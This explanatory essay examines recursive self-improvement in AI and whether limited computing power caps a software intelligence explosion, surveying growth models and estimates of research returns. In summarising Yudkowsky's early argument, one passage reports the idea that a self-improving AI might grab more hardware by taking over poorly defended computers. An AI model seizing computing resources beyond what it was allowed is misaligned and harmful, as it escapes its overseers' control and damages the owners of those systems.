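# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the limits of compute: how far intelligence can replace resources

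## What does it take to improve an AI system, and what would self-improvement change?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that makes their successors better at that same research. The idea dates to the 1960s and was a thought experiment for most of its history, but it now partly describes how AI companies work. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's own codebase by May 2026. If AI eventually takes over all of the research, human thinking will no longer be the scarce input. But research also requires computing power (or compute, meaning the available chips and the calculations they perform), data, money and calendar time, and having more thinking available doesn't automatically provide more of these.

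A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers. A training program gradually adjusts these numbers as the model predicts text or attempts practice tasks, so that its answers improve. Developers can improve a model by running more training on more chips or by finding better training methods, which is the aim of most AI research.

### One idea, from proposal to finished model

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that models learn faster when the easy texts come first. The researcher has dozens of other hunches and has to guess which are worth the computing time. Making that choice takes research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judging that people or AI systems do. Designing the experiment takes both labour and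 data, because someone has to sort the texts by difficulty and write the code that feeds them to the model.

The researcher then trains two small models, identical except for the order of the texts, and compares them, probably repeating the trial several times in case the difference was luck. These runs take little compute, and many ideas fail at this stage.

An idea that works on a small model still has to be tested on a large one, where it may not help. Anthropic reports giving a team of Claude-powered agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000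 of compute, or about $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding that out still took large-scale compute.

If the easy-first ordering passes its large trial, the developer combines it with other successful ideas and starts the final training run, which produces a model for use. This run takes the full dataset and a great many chips, and engineers watch for failures throughout. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new top model takes about three months, though fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on an existing model, is much faster. Every stage costs money, for staff as well as chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate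 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

### What the chips do, and what makes them go further

A developer's use of its chips roughly resembles a school system. Training compute is like the years of teaching that produce a graduate. Experimental compute covers all the trial runs above, small and large, and is like the pilot classes where teachers try new methods before anyone adopts them. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether for a paying customer or as an AI researcher inside the company, and is like the graduate's working hours.

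Human researchers can think without using the company's chips, but AI researchers can't, so once AI does the research, it draws on the same stock of compute as the experiments it proposes. Experiments already use most of that compute at OpenAI, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report: about 90% of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

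Better methods let developers get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, much as fuel economy measures how little petrol a car needs to cover a given distance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it. Effective compute can therefore keep growing on a fixed stock of chips, which is why some people think AI progress might speed itself up without new hardware.

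The multiplication is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence suggesting that algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. They also work through an extreme model in which better methods help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, with a fixed stock of chips, capability eventually stops rising however good the methods become.

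Much depends on whether research labour can replace experimental compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each needs the other to be of much use. Butter and margarine are usually substitutes. Bakers and ovens are closer to complements, since a tenth baker adds almost no bread if the bakery's only oven is already full. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this and is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. If research labour and compute are good substitutes, a large population of AI researchers could use reasoning to make up for experiments it lacks the compute to run. If they are strong complements, most of those researchers would be left waiting for compute.

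### Good's argument, and the step it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic case for expecting runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

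Good expected the price of the first machine to be "exceedingly high". He reckoned that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating a whole human nervous system, and he doubted that backers would put up much more than about £100 million. But when he imagined a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment", he didn't ask what the equipment would cost or how long it would take to arrive.

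Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified because a machine that can design a better machine may improve on itself only slightly, and the next improvement may be harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability, progress slows even though each machine designs a better successor. Economists call this diminishing returns. The machine may also have excellent ideas but too few chips to test them or build the result. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence and make both objections.

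Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", describes recursion in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) as what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Designing a better method of storing and retrieving memories looks like any other programming task. But if the AI uses such a method to think, it can install the improved version in itself and think better when it works on the next task.

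Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year collects a steady amount, so the total grows linearly, $y = mt$. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows in proportion to its current size, $dy/dt = my$, which is exponential growth. He used these equations to explain why he expected past trends to break once the output of research feeds back into the researcher, though he didn't think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI.

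Feedback alone isn't enough, and Yudkowsky has a neat example of it failing. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose one makes itself 20% faster and, generously, can turn all of the extra speed into further optimisation. The second pass adds a fifth of that gain, the third a fifth of the second, and so on:

$$20\% + 4\% + 0.8\% + \dots = 25\%$$

The loop runs forever, but the total gain never passes 25%. Eurisko, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for rewriting rules, but its progress also stalled.

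Yudkowsky concluded from cases like these that a self-improving AI should either flatline or take off explosively, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. That seems too strong, because it more or less assumes that the strength of the feedback loop stays constant, and there are good reasons for it to change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until some other part limits progress. Say training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles.

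Yudkowsky's account of runaway self-improvement, the best known of the early ones, includes a role for hardware. He listed computing power and trials among an AI's "optimization resources" and distinguished these from how well the AI uses them, which is close to the distinction between compute and algorithmic efficiency. He granted that finite hardware sets limits but expected them to lie far above the human level. He also thought a slowly improving AI might begin to improve explosively by getting more machines, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers or renting more cloud computing.

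His main opponent at the time, the economist Robin Hanson, doubted that there was a brilliant redesign to find. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson argued that minds are like cities, which work well because a great many details are right, and which improve gradually. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who trains models, gives a recent version of this view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In his view, agents built on similar models propose similar solutions, so adding more of them produces more repetition, and the time needed to run experiments remains a limit. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it identifies a kind of loss that Good's argument leaves out.

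### Help, automation, acceleration and explosion

Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some writers use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds the condition "given enough compute". Cunningham and colleagues offer definitions that distinguish four situations.

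The weakest is AI helping with research. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes an input, and AI has long had such loops. Chan and colleagues describe a range of help, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of the research.

Full automation becomes possible when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. An AI that matches a good researcher but costs ten times the researcher's salary in chips doesn't meet this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the threshold "automatability", since a company could reach it and still employ people because of regulation or slowness.

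Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of AI capabilities rises even though no outside input, such as staff or training compute, is growing. With chips and staff held fixed, the time taken by each doubling of algorithmic efficiency shows whether this is happening. If successive doublings take 12, 14 and 17 months, AI is still improving, but its growth rate is falling. If each takes 12 months, growth is exponential and its rate is constant. Acceleration requires doubling times that shorten, such as 12, 10 and 8 months. Which pattern occurs depends heavily on the returns to software research, meaning how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of cumulative research effort produces. Acceleration sustained by better software alone, on a fixed stock of compute, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

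Automating AI research doesn't guarantee sustained acceleration. Forethought points out that handing research to AI could speed up progress at first, after which it slows again because the feedback loop is too weak. Acceleration could also, in principle, begin while people still do part of the work, because the definition holds human labour fixed but doesn't remove it.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical system can do that, so the definition describes the shape of a curve up to the point where some limit takes over. Progress can also accelerate forever without exploding, for example if doublings take 12 months, then 11, then 10.5, gradually approaching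 10. Many writers, including Forethought, use the term more loosely for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast.

Evidence for one of these claims can be of almost no use for another. Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's code is strong evidence that AI helps with research, but it doesn't show whether the next doubling of efficiency would come sooner on the same chips. That depends on whether compute replaces thinking as the scarce resource once AI can supply as much research labour as a developer wants. If it does, it also depends on how much better thinking can reduce that scarcity, by choosing experiments well, learning more from each one, or making every chip do more.

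## Can AI progress speed itself up with no new chips?

The simplest way to approach this question is to ignore experiments for now and treat labour as the only input to research. Economists have a standard model for that case, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to software, including a chess program.

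### The growth model

Let $A$ stand for algorithmic efficiency and $L$ for the amount of research labour at work. Efficiency then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant that sets the units. The two exponents do the work.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much effort is wasted when more people work at once. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the workforce speeds progress up by only 41%, because some newcomers try ideas colleagues are already trying, or need results nobody has produced yet. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research and development that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

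The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas get to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI: developers once got an easy gain by removing duplicated text from their training data, and nobody can make that discovery again. The effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

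If $\beta = 1$, a team of constant size adds the same amount of efficiency every year, so the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. If $\beta = 0$, the growth rate stays constant. A negative $\beta$ would mean that each discovery makes the next one so much easier that the growth rate rises even if the team doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues report no such acceleration in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research effort.

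For growth to stay steady, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. In terms of growth rates, $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, and rearranging gives the returns to software research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

This is convenient, because $r$ can come straight from history. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, $r$ is 1.5.

### Letting AI supply the effort

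Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. (This assumes that the efficiency of running models improves in step with the efficiency of training them.) Putting $A$ in place of $L$ gives a growth rate of

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

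Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the workforce's useful output by $2^{\lambda}$ and the difficulty of further progress by $2^{\beta}$. The growth rate rises if the first factor is larger, that is, if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently $r > 1$.

Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Here is what that means with $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

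| $r$ | Each doubling's length compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 12, 7.6, 4.8, 3.0, 1.9 | 2.7 years |

Progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but the change around the threshold is gradual. Over the first few doublings, $r = 0.8$ and $r = 1.2$ would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Duplication also affects the speed of progress, even when $r$ stays the same. With $r = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, compared with 0.63 times without duplication ($\lambda = 1$).

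When $r$ is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total. The total is 110 months at $r = 1.2$ and a little over 32 months at $r = 3$. The model implies that efficiency becomes infinite at that point, so at least one of its assumptions must fail by then. Training time could make the model fail sooner, because at $r = 3$ the fourth doubling takes no longer than it now takes to train a new top AI model.

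Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point to a related flaw in the Jones model. It has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden huge rise in the number of AI researchers produces almost instant progress. They argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't achieve infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. They also note that Jones built the model for an economy whose research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could increase them by orders of magnitude in a few years.

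This model holds the number of chips fixed, but letting it grow steadily wouldn't make an explosion more likely. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of chips and efficiency, so steady growth in chips only adds a constant. When $r$ is below 1, efficiency eventually grows $r/(1-r)$ times as fast as the stock of chips. Progress can therefore be fast even without an explosion. At $r = 0.8$ the multiple is four, so if chips doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double every three months.

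### When there is more than one loop

The model so far assumes that efficiency turns directly into research labour. In practice there are steps in between, and Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that allows for them. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

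The basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, the current level of efficiency affects how easy further improvements are to find, with strength $1-\beta$. In the second, efficiency raises AI capabilities, which speed up research. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.5%. The second loop then has a strength of 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the first loop adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9, which is below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that the 0.5% rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate.

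The simple condition is a special case. If AI supplies all the labour in proportion to $A$, the second loop has strength $\lambda$, and $(1-\beta) + \lambda > 1$ is the same as $\lambda > \beta$. The general form is useful mainly because AI hasn't automated all of research. Elasticities multiply within a loop, so a single low one weakens the whole loop. The strengths of the loops add, so two loops can be enough for self-sustaining acceleration even if each is too weak alone. These numbers can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with today's figures and find that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

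Epidemiologists use a similar threshold. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $a$ is the boost that an improvement could give to later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and $\sigma_f$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If $a$ is 1.5, $\sigma_f$ is 1 and 60% of the boost survives, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.9 and the effects of each improvement die away. If the developer gets better at checking and adopting what its AI systems propose, so that 80% survives, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2 and the effects compound, even if the models are no more intelligent than before.

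Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research, which removes the absurd result of near-instant progress. However much research a developer does, the benefit of a small improvement grows by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}$ in each development cycle. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a six-month cycle, that is at most 20% every six months.

Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a strong loop. A developer can advance quickly with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1 by hiring heavily and buying many chips, and the progress of one with $\mathcal{R}$ just above 1 may look ordinary for years. A self-amplifying phase can also end. In Burtsev's version where each approach to AI has a finite stock of discoveries, difficulty rises without limit as researchers use up the stock, and $\mathcal{R}$ falls back towards zero until somebody finds a new approach.

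Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two developers each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined value is 1.1, so together they would. An estimate made inside a single company could miss this effect.

### Eth and Davidson's case

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the fullest case for runaway AI progress without new chips in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their argument starts with AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Better software would then let a company run more and better AI researchers on the chips it already has. This is their reply to the common objection that runaway progress would need new hardware, and that chip factories take years to build.

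The process could still stop because ideas get harder to find. Human researchers have always faced this difficulty, so the historical record is evidence of how severe it is. If efficiency has doubled more often than research effort has, $r$ is above 1, and AI researchers who could do the same work would produce the next doubling faster than the last. Eth and Davidson think the evidence points to an $r$ around or above 1, with a lot of uncertainty. They see the compute needed for experiments and the time needed for training as the main obstacles, but don't think either rules out an explosion.

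This argument is attractive because it assumes less about the AI than Good's version, which needed a machine far more capable than any human. It needs only an AI that can replace the present researchers, plus a favourable value of one number. Its weakness is that the conclusion then depends entirely on that number.

### Estimates of r

The rough method divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. With more data, a statistician can fit $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to the whole series. The best-documented series Erdil and colleagues use comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that contributors have updated continually. Stockfish made a sudden jump in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, and Erdil and colleagues show that the value of $r$ still depends substantially on how one models such jumps and other noise.

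Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). They also made a separate estimate for language models from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start from past estimates and use their own judgement to adjust for what those estimates leave out.

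Tadepalli's estimates are the most recent and come from a different model. In the Jones model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, and so separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

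An explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little compute for each. The efficiency return is the closest equivalent of $r$.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
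| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | Growth model fitted to the program's history | About 0.8 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Past growth of efficiency against growth of research effort | Around or above 1, very uncertain |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software once AI does the research | Past estimates adjusted by judgement | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Growth model, with papers as the measure of effort | Central values between 1 and 3, wide ranges |
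| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Same | Central value higher than for the other two fields, but below 3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, 2022 to 2025 | Efficiency growth against OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | Efficiency growth against growth of research inputs | 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) |

Most of the central values are at or above 1, and every stated range includes 1. Several of the estimates draw on the same few measurements of how fast AI software has improved, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

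Tadepalli's capability return is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on tests by METR, an AI evaluation group, that measure a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. The length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months. To convert this length into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths follow a distribution in which very long tasks are rare but never negligible. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of draws led to an explosion, and efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of them all.

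The biggest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of Tadepalli's draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published measurements of the rate differ by a factor of about ten, so better data could move the 49% figure a long way in either direction. That figure also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

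Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic worry about fitting these models. They report that measures of research effort often explain progress no better than the assumption that effort has no effect ($\lambda = 0$). They recommend at least checking this before trusting a measure.

### Was it the researchers or the compute?

During the years these estimates cover, developers' compute grew quickly alongside their staff. If more compute for experiments helped researchers find better algorithms, then an estimate that counts only people or papers attributes to them gains that came partly from chips. Erdil and colleagues mention this as a way to mismeasure the inputs. It matters a great deal here because, in the scenario this section considers, research labour keeps growing while the number of chips stays fixed.

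Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI make it possible to see how large the problem is. They put the annual growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1, of staff at 0.85 and of compute at 1.3. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 3.0, 2.3 and 3.7 each year.) If staff get all the credit, then

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.85} \approx 1.3$$

which would mean an explosion. Ho and Whitfill instead count both inputs, giving compute a weight of 0.67 because they reckon it takes up about two thirds of research spending:

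$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

That is almost exactly on the threshold. But it is the return to increasing labour and compute together. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, a doubling of labour raises the total research input by just $2^{0.33}$, or 26%. The number to compare with 1 is then a third of $r$:

$$0.33 \times 0.96 \approx 0.32$$

The estimate for this company has gone from well above the threshold to far below it, using the same data. Ho and Whitfill apply this threefold cut to all their estimates, including those based on papers, and every one falls below 1.

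The size of the cut depends on the share of spending used as a weight. Ho and Whitfill's plausible range for that share, 0.59 to 0.75, gives a cut by a factor of 2.4 to 4, but using the share this way makes sense only if developers operate in competitive markets. The calculation also uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. If labour replaces compute more easily than that, the cut shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. If it replaces compute less easily, a fixed stock of compute eventually caps the research input, and no finite value of $r$ estimated this way would be high enough to sustain the explosion.

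These estimates may overstate how fast the inputs grew, because OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Slower input growth would mean a higher $r$, but the correction would have to be very large to undo the threefold cut. With efficiency growing at the same rate, $r$ would reach 3 only if the true research input had grown by about 44% a year, whereas Ho and Whitfill's weighted figure implies that it more than tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill also mention that outside ideas may be less useful to leading developers, because nobody has shown that they work at the largest scale.

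A stronger reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Because both inputs double, the threefold cut disappears and the relevant number is 0.96 again, or higher with the correction for outside research. How far this works depends on which experiments researchers need. If an experiment is informative only if it uses, say, a hundredth of the chips that the final training run will use, the number of experiments stays the same however efficient the software becomes.

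Others object that counting researchers is not enough, because future AI researchers would be smarter as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill agree that this matters but don't think anyone knows whether accounting for it would raise or lower $r$. Greater intelligence might help research far more than greater numbers, which would raise $r$. But if research output is measured by intelligence instead of effective compute, it has probably grown much more slowly, which would lower $r$.

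The measure of output also has problems. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software, so they assumed a constant rate of progress, though reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Some evidence also suggests that algorithmic gains are larger in bigger training runs. If so, growing compute has inflated the measured output as well as the input, and researchers would achieve less with the chips they already have than past progress suggests.

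Eth and Davidson's argument could still be right, but the historical values of $r$ don't make it likely or unlikely by themselves. Crediting compute differently changed the estimate for OpenAI by a factor of four, more than the difference between most of the central estimates in the table. More years of similar data wouldn't help much while staff and compute keep rising together.

Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. A developer could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and see how much that changes the improvements they find. It could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that running the second test at the largest scale requires enough compute to train a model of that size.

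## Can more research labour make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments?

The case for a compute bottleneck is that nobody can tell whether a new training method works without running experiments. A huge population of AI researchers could waste less compute, for instance by dropping bad ideas early. But once they are learning all they can from each experiment, adding more researchers won't speed up research, because its pace is limited by how fast the chips can run experiments.

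Progress might still be very fast. Sceptics reply that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more experiments than the one before. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would jump when AI took over the research, then slow again. The size of the jump depends on how well extra labour can substitute for missing experiments.

### The ceiling on research speed

Economists usually approach this kind of question with the constant-elasticity production function. It gives the pace of research, $Y$, for any combination of experimental compute, $K$, and research labour, $L$:

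$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

All three quantities equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much research currently depends on compute. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 1% more compute speeds up research by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The parameter $\rho$ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ. A negative $\rho$ means that σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, while a positive $\rho$ means they are substitutes. When $\rho = 0$, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

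Suppose compute stays at 1, the inputs have equal weights and $\rho = -0.4$. With ten times the labour, $L^{\rho}$ is $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and raising that to the power $1/\rho = -2.5$ gives a speed-up of 2.4. As labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and the average towards 0.5, so the speed-up approaches but never exceeds $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 5.7.

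| Research labour, relative to today | Speed-up at σ = 0.71 ($\rho = -0.4$) | Speed-up at σ = 0.83 ($\rho = -0.2$) | Speed-up at σ = 1 ($\rho = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The weights also affect the ceiling, though they get less attention. The ceiling is $\alpha^{1/\rho}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. Raising $\alpha$ from one half to two thirds, roughly the value Ho and Whitfill inferred from research spending, lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at $\rho = -0.4$ and from 32 to 7.6 at $\rho = -0.2$.

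Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for runaway progress depends on σ once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is still $r > 1$. If σ is exactly 1, it is $(1-\alpha)\,r > 1$, the condition behind Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut. If σ is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if $\beta$ is negative, but then a fixed team of human researchers could also produce it, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

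In practice, nothing changes abruptly at σ = 1, even though the formal conditions change there. At σ = 0.99 research does have a ceiling, but with equal weights it is $2^{99}$ times today's pace, too high for any developer to notice. The important question is whether the ceiling is closer to 5 or 500 times today's pace.

### Evidence from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI made the pessimistic case in a blog post. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. For example, the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. On that basis, Epoch's researchers expected a software-only explosion to fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

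Tom Davidson quotes this passage and reconstructs its reasoning in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 means that research could never go more than about six times faster than it does today, and it would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. He reports that other estimates from economics put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to about 100 times today's speed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's later work, but cautions that this range describes ordinary capital, not AI. An elasticity of 0.5 would put the ceiling at 2.

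Davidson's main objection is to applying these numbers to AI research at all. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. Under the formula, doubling labour while compute stays the same speeds up research by 38% at σ = 0.71 and by 41% at σ = 1. Researchers could hardly distinguish these two values of σ using data from that range, but with a hundred times the labour, research speeds up by factors of 3.9 and 10 respectively.

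Estimates of σ also tend to rise when economists study longer periods, since firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In principle they could even do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so replace an experiment with pure thought. He offers this only as a toy example. (An AI's thoughts run on chips too, so it would be a terrible use of them.)

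The factory estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but their median exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the factory estimates, even without superhuman AI.

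Davidson puts the most weight on two other arguments. In the first, he sets σ aside and estimates how fast research could go with today's chips and an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every layer of the software, options that a washing-machine factory mostly lacks. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below a 10-fold speed-up implausible and doubts any below 30-fold, so he thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This comes close to assuming the answer, because the height of the ceiling is what the two sides disagree about, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low one. Still, informed guesses about AI research are probably a better guide than measurements of factories.

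His other main argument is that the formula treats research like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, when there may be several separate routes to better AI. Researchers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, have models produce their own training data, or improve the software that lets a model use tools. The bottleneck has to block all of these routes to stop an explosion. That seems right, but researchers may first exhaust the routes that need the least compute.

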